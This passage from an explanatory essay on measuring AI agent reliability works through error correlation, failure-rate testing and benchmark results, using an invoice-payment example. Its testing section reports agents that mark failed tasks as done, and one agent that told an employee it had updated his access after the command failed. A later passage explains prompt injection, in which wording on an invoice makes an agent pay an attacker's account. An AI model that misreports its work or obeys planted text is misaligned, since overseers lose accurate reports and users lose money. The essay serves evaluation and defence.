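If e is the probability of leaving the correct paths from a point still on them, the chain rule gives LeCun's formula whenever e is constant, even if errors aren't independent. Showing that errors are correlated therefore doesn't refute his argument by itself. His critics have to show that e falls as the text grows, or that a model can get back to a correct answer after a mistake. Without such recovery, e would have to fall fast enough that its values at all the tokens add up to a finite sum. Otherwise the chance of a correct answer would approach zero as the text grows.

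Errors that breed errors don't affect the chance of a clean run, because they act only after the first error. Suppose the error rate is 1% after a clean history, and each earlier error in the run adds 10 percentage points. Liu and colleagues describe a model of this kind, which they have not fitted to data. Over 20 steps it gives approximately these results:

| | Earlier errors have no effect | Each earlier error adds 10 points |
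|---|---|---|
| Error-free runs | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Average number of errors per run | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Average number of errors in runs with at least one | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Marginal error rate at step 20 | 1% | 6.1% |

An analyst who measured the marginal rates in the last column and multiplied them as if the errors were independent would predict that only 56% of runs would be clean. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed is an effect of this kind, and so is much of what happened in Razied's chess games. It makes bad runs worse, because an invoice run with three errors is harder to correct than a run with one, and the agent that made them may be less able to notice them.

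### Do correlated errors make long runs fail faster?

*Beyond pass@1*, whose upper limit on error-free runs failed for the blurred scans, claims that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than p^n. Its appendix considers a task of T steps, each with an error rate of ε, where the covariance between any two errors is ρε². Covariance is the probability that both happen minus the probability that both would happen if they were independent. The appendix gives this upper limit on the chance of an error-free run:

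exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

The second term lowers the limit as the correlation rises. The two-step case shows that it should work the other way. Let c be the covariance, so that both steps are wrong with probability ε² + c. The chance that neither is wrong is then

1 − 2ε + (ε² + c) = (1 − ε)² + c

A positive covariance c raises the chance of a clean run by exactly c. With the blurred scans, c is 0.004 − 0.0001 = 0.0039, which accounts for the 39 extra clean invoices in 10,000.

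In its main text, *Beyond pass@1* also claims that the probability of failure grows at least in proportion to ε × e^(ρT), where e is the base of natural logarithms. This can't be right if the marginal rates are fixed, because Boole's inequality limits the probability of at least one error to εT, which grows only in proportion to T.

The paper infers the correlation from its measurements, in which success seemed to decline faster than independent errors would allow. On a rough comparison, however, success declined more slowly than p^n. Averaged over ten models, it fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. Under p^n, the longest tasks would need only 2.4 times as many steps as the shortest to produce that fall. The paper's examples list 3 to 6 steps for short tasks and 15 to 25 for a task in the second-longest group. The comparison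 is limited because the groups contain different tasks, and averaging over strong and weak models also makes a decline look gentler.

With three or more steps, positive correlation between every pair of errors does not guarantee more clean runs than independence would give. Suppose each of three steps is wrong half the time, and the number of errors in a run is always odd, with one error in three quarters of runs and three errors in the rest. Every pair of errors is independent, yet no run is clean, while full independence would leave 12.5% clean. If one run in ten is instead either entirely right or entirely wrong, with equal chances, every pair becomes positively correlated, but only 5% of runs are clean. This example is contrived. A shared cause of errors, such as a blurred scan, normally makes clean runs more common than they would be under independence. By the chain rule, a run is at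 least as likely to be clean as under independence if each step errs no more often when all earlier steps were right than it does on average.

Error rates measured on isolated steps can understate the rates inside a run. A developer may test a step with a short, correct input, but in a real run the same step follows a long record of earlier work. If the error rate is 1% in the isolated test and 2% after a clean history in a real run, 66.8% of 20-step runs are free of errors instead of the expected 81.8%. The developer might attribute the shortfall to correlation between errors, although it arises because the isolated test underestimated the error rate.

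This happened in the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues. Most of their models were almost perfect on the first turn, which only adds a number to zero. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they ran without step-by-step reasoning, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That requires an error rate of about 4.5% per turn after a clean history. Self-conditioning can't explain the increase, because before its first error a model has no errors of its own to influence it. The company's limit of 5 per million therefore applies to the error rate inside real runs.

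### How small gains in accuracy lengthen runs

If each step has the same probability p of being right whenever all earlier steps were right, the chance of an error-free run of n steps is p^n, even if errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues' formula for the longest run at a required success rate s, ln(s)/ln(p) steps, therefore doesn't require independence. When the error rate 1 − p is small, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. The table gives the largest whole number of steps that keeps the chance of an error-free run at or above s.

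| Probability that a step is right | s = 50% | s = 99% | s = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | none | none |
| 99% | 68 | 1 | none |
| 99.9% | 692 | 10 | none |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 1 |
| 99.9995% | 138,629 | 2,010 | 20 |

A gain of one percentage point in accuracy per step adds far more steps when accuracy is already high. At s = 50%, an improvement from 80% to 81% adds about a fifth of a step, while an improvement from 98% to 99% adds about 35 steps. Sinha and colleagues calculate that for the length at s = 50% to keep doubling from one step, accuracy per step would have to rise from 50% to 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7% and 95.8%. Each gain is smaller than the last, so progress could appear to slow in a test of single steps while the feasible length grew exponentially.

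Razied used the same arithmetic to argue that even halving the error rate, which he considered an outstanding feat, would only double the length of a coherent text. The two sides agree on the formula but disagree about how hard each halving is, which the formula doesn't determine. It also doesn't predict how p changes over a long run, and Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

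For the invoice company, an accuracy of 99.9995% per step, or 5 errors per million, is just enough for its 20 steps. If it extended the process to 40 steps and kept the same target, it could allow only 2.5 errors per million at each step. If it combined steps to get back to ten, it could allow 10 per million, but each combined step would contain more work and might go wrong more often.

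## Measuring the error rate and knowing what a test can prove

The invoice company can accept a failure in 1 of 10,000 runs, and it now has to find out whether its agent meets that target. It could test each of the 20 steps separately, but each step can err in at most 5 of every million runs, and errors that rare take a very long time to show up. Testing whole runs is quicker because it measures the target rate directly. It also tests each step with the history it would have in real use.

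The company could let the agent work alongside the clerks for some weeks. The agent would process every incoming invoice and send its payments to a simulated bank, while the clerks' payments went out as usual. An accountant would then decide for each invoice whether the agent's payment was right.

### Testing the real mix and counting silent failures

The test needs the same mix of invoices as the real work, because the average success rate depends heavily on the mix. In Li and colleagues' test of 507 business workflows, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8.3% of attempts at car insurance tasks. Its overall average of 32.1% would be a poor estimate for either. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts at the same tasks can't make up for an unrepresentative selection.

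The company also can't rely on the agent to report its failures. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 84.9% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally and marked the task as done. In 67.2%, it had also changed the database and its last command had returned no explicit error. A company that counted only runs that ended abnormally would have found about one in seven of these failures.

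In one of these failures, an employee asked for write access to an internal application. The agent's command failed because he already had read-only access, but the agent told him it had updated his access. The accountant at the invoice company therefore has to check where the money would have gone rather than rely on the agent's report.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two agents each handle 90% of invoices correctly. Agent A always succeeds on nine tenths of the invoices and always fails on the rest. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every invoice. If each agent tries every invoice five times, their results look very different:

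| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |

The company pays each invoice once, so it would have 100 failures a day with either agent. The other two measures show how the failures are distributed across invoices. With agent A, the company could send the difficult tenth to a clerk if it could recognise them, but retrying them would be useless. With agent B, a second attempt at a failed invoice usually works.

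Each agent has a 59% chance of handling five different invoices in a row correctly if the invoices arrive at random from the mix, but pass^5 does not measure that chance.

Real models differ in much the same way. Two of the models that Li and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, had nearly the same average over 20 attempts at each workflow:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
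|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Workflows with at least one success | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Workflows with 20 successes | 45.6% | 13.4% |
| Workflows with both successes and failures | 25.4% | 80.5% |

About 70% of Astra's failures came from workflows on which it never succeeded, compared with 14% of Kimi's. Astra is closer to agent A, and Kimi to agent B.

The third row counts the workflows on which each model passed all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues instead estimate pass^20 by raising each workflow's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a workflow with 19 successes contributes 0.36 instead of zero. Their estimates are 46.9% and 17.6% for these two models and 10.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen actually passed all 20 attempts on 38 workflows, or 7.5%.

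### Has reliability kept up with capability?

In *New Paper*, a summary of their work for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the AI industry has no good tools for measuring reliability and not even a good definition of it. The study itself, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposes twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
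| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether repeated runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether they use them in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other resource use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and names change |
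| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How severe the violations are when it does |

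Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and on 26 customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. Each model ran every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the models afterwards how confident they were.

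Over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, while outcome consistency stayed low and discrimination improved little. The models coped well with failing tools but were often sensitive to rewording of the task. The most common rule violation on *τ-bench* was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of mistake an invoice company would worry about most. An earlier version with 14 models reached the same general conclusion, according to a review on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews.

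The conclusion depends on how the study defines reliability. If a model succeeds on a task with frequency p, the outcome score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A model that fails every task therefore gets a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to separate consistency from ability. The formula corrects a mistake that readers found in an earlier version.

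They discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, so nobody would need to measure capability and reliability separately. They accept this for a model with perfect accuracy but consider current models far from it. The formula shows how the two converge: if a model fails on average in a fraction e of its runs, its average outcome score can't be lower than 1 − 4e. At the company's target of 1 failure in 10,000, that minimum is 0.9996, so any agent that met the target would get a nearly perfect score for outcome consistency. The metric is useful for comparing agents that fail often, but the company's decision depends mainly on the failure rate and what failures cost.

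Results from newer models also qualify the finding that consistency has hardly improved. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 42% of workflows, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. For OpenAI's models, the share was 76% with GPT-5.2, 66% with GPT-5.4, 71% with GPT-5.6-sol and 25% with GPT-6 Astra. Both of the newest models are therefore more consistent than their predecessors, though this is partly because Astra failed the same 29% of workflows every time. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so the models alone may not explain the difference in findings.

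Other tests from autumn 2026 still show large gaps between occasional and repeated success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage analytical tasks, grouped by whether the right decision is to go ahead, divert or stop. On the tasks that called for diverting, 11 of 13 agents had no task where they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of them. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on the tasks that called for stopping, getting either all three attempts right or none. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 of 87 tasks were passed at least once in five repeats, but only 12 were passed every time.

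*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of the same metrics but advises against combining them into one score. It also recommends that firms set a minimum for each result before the test begins. The invoice company should set its minimums in advance too, because after three weeks of testing it will be tempted to explain away a failure.

### Errors in the answer key

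A test detects failures only as reliably as someone can tell right outcomes from wrong ones. Benchmark designers supply answer keys, but these contain mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 older benchmarks on which leading models had stopped improving at around 90–95%. Many researchers had assumed that faulty questions caused most of the remaining errors.

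Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, such as an arithmetic problem that began with ten stalls of cows and ended with twenty. They called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, 30 of the 300 sampled questions were faulty. The models made an average of 18.8 errors on the original questions and 4.3 on the cleaned ones, so faulty questions caused 77% of the apparent errors. The remaining errors were real, and some were systematic. When the correct answer to a division problem was a prime number, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded it up by one in 20% of cases, although the division left no remainder. An error like this can easily go unnoticed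 among faulty questions. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the questions are faulty whichever model is tested.

The cleaning method also misses a faulty question when every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, because nobody then inspects it. Vendrow and colleagues therefore regard the number of faults they found as a minimum.

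Benchmarks for agents have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Agents were much more accurate on those 26 tasks than on all 50. Calibration was also better, since an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. With a wrong key, the same correct solution is usually graded as wrong every time, which lowers average accuracy but not consistency.

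Simulated customers can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 replies from their simulated customers, and the models flagged 6.3% as containing claims that the scenario did not support. People reviewed 60 of the flagged replies and confirmed only about half. But even a small percentage of faulty replies would be enough to hide a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

In the invoice test, the clerks' payments may contain errors, so they can't serve as the answer key on their own. If the clerks get 4 payments in 10,000 wrong, a perfect agent would disagree with them on 12 of 30,000 invoices. The accountant has to investigate every disagreement to find out who was right. The accountant also has to check the cases where the agent and the clerk agree, because both may have misread 03/04 as the third of April.

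### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the agent handles n invoices and the accountant finds no failure. If the true failure rate is f and the runs are independent of one another, the chance of this result is

(1 − f)^n ≈ e^(−fn)

This chance falls to 5% when fn is about 3 (more exactly, 2.996). An agent with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of getting through n runs without a failure. Statisticians say that n runs without a failure bound the failure rate at 3/n with 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three.

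To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, which is 30 days of invoices. Testing the steps separately would take much longer. To bound the error rate of a single step at 5 per million, the company would need 600,000 executions without an error, or 600 days.

The 95% doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of meeting the target. It describes how seldom an unacceptable agent would pass. The test is also hard on acceptable agents:

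| True failure rate | Expected failures in 30,000 runs | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

An agent with half the allowed failure rate would still fail the test 78% of the time. To be reasonably sure of passing, an agent needs a failure rate at most a tenth of the target. The company could plan a longer test that allows one failure. With exactly one failure in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the test would need about 47,000 runs.

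The company must not restart the count after each failure and keep testing until it gets 30,000 clean runs in a row. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would reach that number after about 190 days on average, even if it never improved. Testing many versions and keeping whichever one passes creates the same problem, because on average one of every 20 versions with that failure rate will pass.

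The rule also assumes that the accountant catches every failure. If the accountant misses one in five, the company needs 37,500 clean runs instead of 30,000. At five minutes per invoice, checking even 30,000 invoices takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

Most published benchmarks are far too small to establish such a low rate. OpenAI's o1 model, in its high-effort setting, made no errors on the cleaned versions of four sets of arithmetic problems. The sets contain 694 questions in total, so even this perfect record bounds the error rate only at about 1 in 230.

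### When test cases come in clusters

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. Invoices from the same supplier usually have the same layout, so an agent that reads one correctly will probably read the next one correctly. A hundred such invoices provide less evidence than a hundred from different suppliers.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

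In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, a Sonnet model repeated 87 tasks, and the variance of its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. The correlation between runs of the same task is therefore 0.143/0.183, or 0.78. With five runs per task, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.78 = 4.1, so the 435 runs are worth about 106 independent ones. Repeating the same tasks endlessly would raise this only to about 111. Milletarì and Kundu derive the general result that repeating tasks reduces the uncertainty caused by the agent's variability, but only new tasks reduce the uncertainty about untested tasks.

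Suppose the company's 30,000 invoices come from 300 suppliers, with 100 invoices each, and that ρ is only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the test is equivalent to about 5,040 independent runs. A test without failures bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 1,700 instead of 1 in 10,000. With 100 invoices per supplier, the company would need almost 180,000 invoices to reach its target. If the agent gets either all of a supplier's invoices right or none, ρ is 1, and the 30,000-invoice test gives a bound of 1 in 100.

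These figures are rough because the design effect describes how much an average varies, not how likely a test is to contain no failures. A test without failures also provides no estimate of ρ, since it doesn't show whether failures would be clustered. The company has to estimate ρ from tests with more failures and assume that rare failures cluster to the same degree.

Clustering matters less if the 300 suppliers are the only ones the company will ever have, because the test then covers all of them. It matters most for new suppliers, whose invoices may look different from any in the test.

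### Changed models, changed inputs and attackers

A test applies to one combination of model, instructions and software. If the provider replaces the model every two months, a 30-day test takes half the time each version is available. If the company relies on the old version's result instead, it is assuming that the new version is at least as good. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a task could make an agent fail, so even an edit to the instructions may change the failure rate.

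Even if the agent stays the same, the mix of invoices can change. If 1% of the 30,000 test invoices came from American suppliers, the agent handled 300 of them. Three hundred runs without a failure put an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the failure rate for American invoices. This is tolerable while they make up 1% of the total, because they would then cause at most 1 failure in 10,000 runs overall. If the company expands and their share grows to 10%, they could cause 1 failure in 1,000 runs, ten times the target. The company could prepare for this by testing many more American invoices than it currently receives and weighting the results to match the real mix.

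Attackers pose a harder problem because they choose the inputs. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a document or web page so that a model that reads it follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Suppose a certain wording on an invoice makes the agent pay a different account, and appears by accident once in a million invoices. There is a 97% chance that a test of 30,000 invoices would not include it. But a fraudster who discovers the wording can put it on every invoice he sends, so its rarity among ordinary invoices does not protect against him.

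An attack doesn't have to work every time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate for attacks is therefore meaningful only with the number of attempts and the skill of the attacker.

Most reliability tests leave attackers out. Rabanser and colleagues exclude them explicitly and measure only natural variation and accidental faults. Li and colleagues instructed their simulated customers to cooperate. The company would need a separate test in which people try to defraud the agent. If they fail, this shows that those people found no way to do it in the time they had. The rule of three doesn't apply to this result because their attempts aren't a random sample.

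### Rates too low to test

A test can realistically confirm an error rate of 1 in 10,000, at least if the agent and its inputs don't change, but not the stricter limits used in engineering. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even the invoice company's limit for ruinous payments, one in 36.5 million runs, would take 300 years to confirm at 1,000 invoices a day.

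NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined three ways to demonstrate such low rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The first is ordinary testing, which they found would take far too long. The second is a reliability growth model, which predicts the future failure rate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. They concluded that these models still require excessive testing. The third is to have separate teams each write a version of the program and to multiply the versions' failure rates. This requires the versions to fail independently, and they argued that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low rates.

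Software agents can be tested faster than aircraft because a company can run a million copies at once, which would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But the test would need 3 billion hours of realistic, varied inputs and a way to recognise every failure. If the inputs come from a simulator, the test measures only the failure rate in the simulator. If they are variations on a few thousand real cases, the design effect removes most of the gain from running so many copies.

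Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing can't establish ultra-high reliability in software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them in its discussion of IEC 61508. The standard highly recommends statistical testing at safety integrity level 4, but acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

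A Bayesian calculation, which combines the test result with what people believed beforehand, shows why a good record is not enough. Suppose every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test. After T years without a failure, the chance of s more years without one is

T / (T + s)

Ten years without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of another ten. The chance of a billion failure-free hours would be about 1 in 11,000. Someone already confident in the system would arrive at a much higher figure, but mostly because of that prior belief rather than the test.

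When engineers need an error rate too low to measure directly, they have to infer it from rates they can measure. Suppose the agent sends 1 payment in 1,000 to a wrong account, and a separate check misses 1 wrong account in 1,000. The company can confirm the agent's rate by testing it on a few thousand invoices, and the check's rate by testing it on a few thousand made-up wrong account numbers. If the two fail independently, a wrong payment gets through once in a million runs. But if the check misses a tenth of the wrong accounts the agent produces, because both fail on the same confusing invoices, a wrong payment gets through once in 10,000 runs.

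To rule this out by observation, the company would have to test the check on the agent's own mistakes. The check would need to catch about 3,000 of them in a row to confirm that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000. At one mistake per 1,000 runs, collecting that many would take 3 million runs, or a little over eight years, which is as long as testing the combined system directly. To get an answer sooner, the company has to assume something about how the errors depend on each other.

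## Checking whether errors within a run are independent

Errors are too rare to study at the invoice company's target rate, but the company can learn how an agent's errors depend on one another by testing it on difficult invoices or with a weaker model. The company measures how often the agent gets each of the 20 steps right in isolation, multiplies these rates, and compares the product with the share of whole runs that succeed. If every step succeeds 99% of the time in isolation, the product is 81.8%. If 90% of whole runs succeed, the errors may be concentrated in a few runs. If only 70% succeed, the steps are probably harder inside a run than in isolation.

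Two studies of long runs have conflicting results. In one, agents completed far more runs than the product of their per-step success rates would predict. In the other, models that were almost perfect at single steps soon failed when they had to do many in a row.

### Chains of up to 20 subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench*, from the software company Postman, allows this comparison directly. Its 467 tasks take place in 13 simulated worlds, each a set of business services that an agent uses by sending requests. Each task begins like a support ticket. In one, a nightly download has failed because an access token expired, and the agent must renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it with its reference number.

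Postman's generator built each world one subtask at a time, starting every new subtask from the state that a successful run had left. Of the 467 tasks, 241 are single subtasks. The other 226 are chains, in which the agent starts at the beginning of a world and works towards a goal up to 20 subtasks later. Single subtasks and chains therefore use the same services. Each of the 19 models attempted every task five times. To pass, an agent had to leave the right data in the system and get every field of its final answer right.

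In two of the worlds, no model passed the 20-subtask chain. The grader in those worlds checked intermediate steps that the instructions didn't mention, although a reference solution passed. Postman left these two worlds out of the main comparison, along with two that were too short, leaving nine. It then multiplied the success rates on single subtasks, separately for each model and world, to predict the success rates on chains. For chains of two subtasks, the average prediction and result were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the prediction was 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4%.

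The agreement at two subtasks is weak evidence of independence, because large differences in individual worlds cancelled each other out. The gap also opened well before 20 subtasks, as GPT-5.5's results show:

| Subtasks in the chain | Prediction from its 94.9% average on single subtasks | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 59% | 75.0% |
| 15 | 46% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 35% | 72.7% |

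These observed rates include the worlds where no model passed the longest chain. Without those worlds, GPT-5.5 passed 88.9% of the 20-subtask chains.

### Does the gap show that errors are correlated?

The paper gives two plausible explanations for the gap, selective grading and correlated competence. Under selective grading, a chain can pass even if the agent got some subtasks wrong or skipped them, because earlier results don't affect the grade unless later work depends on them. By design, the worlds contain few such dependencies. Successful runs of 20 subtasks made a median of 14 tool calls, which suggests that the agents skipped many subtasks.

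By a rough calculation, selective grading could account for nearly all of the gap between predicted and observed success. A prediction of 41.4% for 20 subtasks corresponds to about 95.7% for each. If success depended on only seven of them, independent errors would give 0.957^7, or about 73%, close to the observed 74.4%.

Leaving out the two worlds that nobody passed makes this problem worse, because the grader checked intermediate subtasks most strictly in those worlds. Including them lowers the success rate at 20 subtasks from 74.4% to 60.9%.

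Correlated competence means that an agent that handles the early subtasks of a world tends to handle the later ones too. The calculation treats each model and world separately, so differences between models or between worlds can't explain the gap. Either attempts must differ in some way, such as the quality of an early plan, or the agent must learn something early that helps it later. For example, an agent that has worked out how to renew a token in one subtask doesn't have to work it out again.

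The benchmark shows that multiplying success rates from isolated tests can badly underestimate how often an agent reaches the right end result, but not how much of the difference comes from correlated errors. Finding out would require grading every subtask inside the chains, which may be possible with the 44,362 transcripts Postman has published.

### Where the failures fell

Across the nine worlds, 219 of 855 runs with 20 subtasks failed. In 169 of these failures (77%), the agent put the system into the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. In the invoice process, this would be like paying the right supplier the right amount and then filing the wrong payment reference.

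But 167 of these 169 failures came from two of the nine worlds. The 19 models together passed 4 of 95 runs in one and 17 of 95 in the other. In the other seven worlds they passed 615 of 665, or 92.5%, about the same as their 92.9% on single subtasks. The overall average of 74.4% is far from the pass rate in either group, and a different set of nine worlds could easily have changed it. Postman concludes that longer chains are harder mainly because they are more likely to contain a subtask or a final answer that the agent tends to get wrong.

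Repeated attempts also show that failures cluster by task. Depending on the model, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 85.4% to 92.3% of tasks, and all five succeeded on 42.2% to 86.1%. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of succeeding on all five attempts was 26.3 points below its average success rate. For the frontier models, the gap was only 1.8 to 3.8 points, so most of their failures must have recurred on the same tasks.

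### The running-sum experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail on long tasks even when they are given the plan and the knowledge they need. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The experimenters chose each word and put the dictionary in the prompt, so the model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

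Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, made almost no mistakes over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. If we multiplied the success rates for lookup and addition, we would expect almost perfect runs, but even Qwen3-32B made an error within 15 turns in most runs.

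The decline in accuracy per turn could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from self-conditioning on earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the record of earlier turns. In one version, all the earlier answers were correct, so any decline by turn 100 had to come from the record's length. In the others, they made a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong and kept the length the same.

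Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with a perfect record, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Larger models declined less, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect for 100 turns. But these large models became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt, so a model with many wrong answers in its record continues the pattern by giving more.

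The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not become less accurate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, so they may be less likely to continue whatever text they are given. The software also deleted their earlier reasoning, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned about a new turn. Asking Gemma3 to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Showing non-reasoning models only the most recent turns helped, but this works only if a step doesn't need older information.

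The running sum is much simpler than most agents' work, so Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, because the agents repeated earlier mistakes or built new plans on them. These percentages are estimates, since people can often disagree about which step in such a task was wrong.

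### Are newer models immune?

The reasoning models also completed far more steps at once. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues increased the number of words in a single turn until a model's accuracy fell below 80%. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps, which is 20 times the invoice company's limit. The model received all the words together, so it could in principle add several at a time, which an agent can't do when each step depends on the result of the last.

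Later models, tested on other long tasks, still perform worse as the tasks get longer. On *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less accurate as the work progressed. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write programs that simulate 3D scenes. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short sequences, and the same was true of Claude Fable 5.1 when it worked through the Claude Code software. Astra declined much less when it worked through OpenAI's Codex software, so the decline depends on more than the model. These scores can't be compared with GPT-5's 2,176 steps.

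Neither benchmark separates the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) separates them for long written answers by changing how much of a model's earlier text is correct. Errors in the earlier text led to more errors later, and the text as a whole mattered about twice as much as its last ten statements. Accuracy still fell as the text grew when the share of errors stayed fixed. This agrees with the running-sum experiments.

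Some evidence suggests that earlier errors also affect more recent commercial models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave models reasoning problems with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. If the mistakes had no effect, the ranking of problems by difficulty for each model would be roughly the same in both cases. After two mistakes, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the difference will be due to chance, and a correlation doesn't show how far accuracy fell. But the results are a reason not to assume that every newer model shares the Qwen3 reasoning models' immunity to earlier errors.

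Small models can repeat an error simply by copying it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) recorded a failed tool call and its error message in the conversation, then let the model try again. All six models became more likely to write the same call. They repeated it word for word in 19% of cases, although they had never chosen it before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, whatever message followed it. An invoice agent with this habit would look up a wrong purchase order number, see that it doesn't exist, and look it up again.

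### How the two results fit together

A company can multiply three different sets of error rates, and each gives a different prediction. Take the earlier example of an agent that errs on 1% of steps in isolation and on 2% after a clean history in a real run, and suppose that every earlier error adds 10 percentage points. Over 20 steps, the predictions are:

| Error rates that the company multiplies | Predicted share of error-free runs |
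|---|---|
| Each step in isolation (1%) | 81.8% |
| Each step averaged over all real runs (rising from 2% to about 12%) | about 30% |
| Each step in real runs without an earlier error (2%) | 66.8% |

By the chain rule, the true share is 66.8%. For the same agent, multiplying the isolated rates would lead someone to conclude that long runs go worse than they would if errors were independent, while multiplying the averages from real runs would suggest that they go much better.

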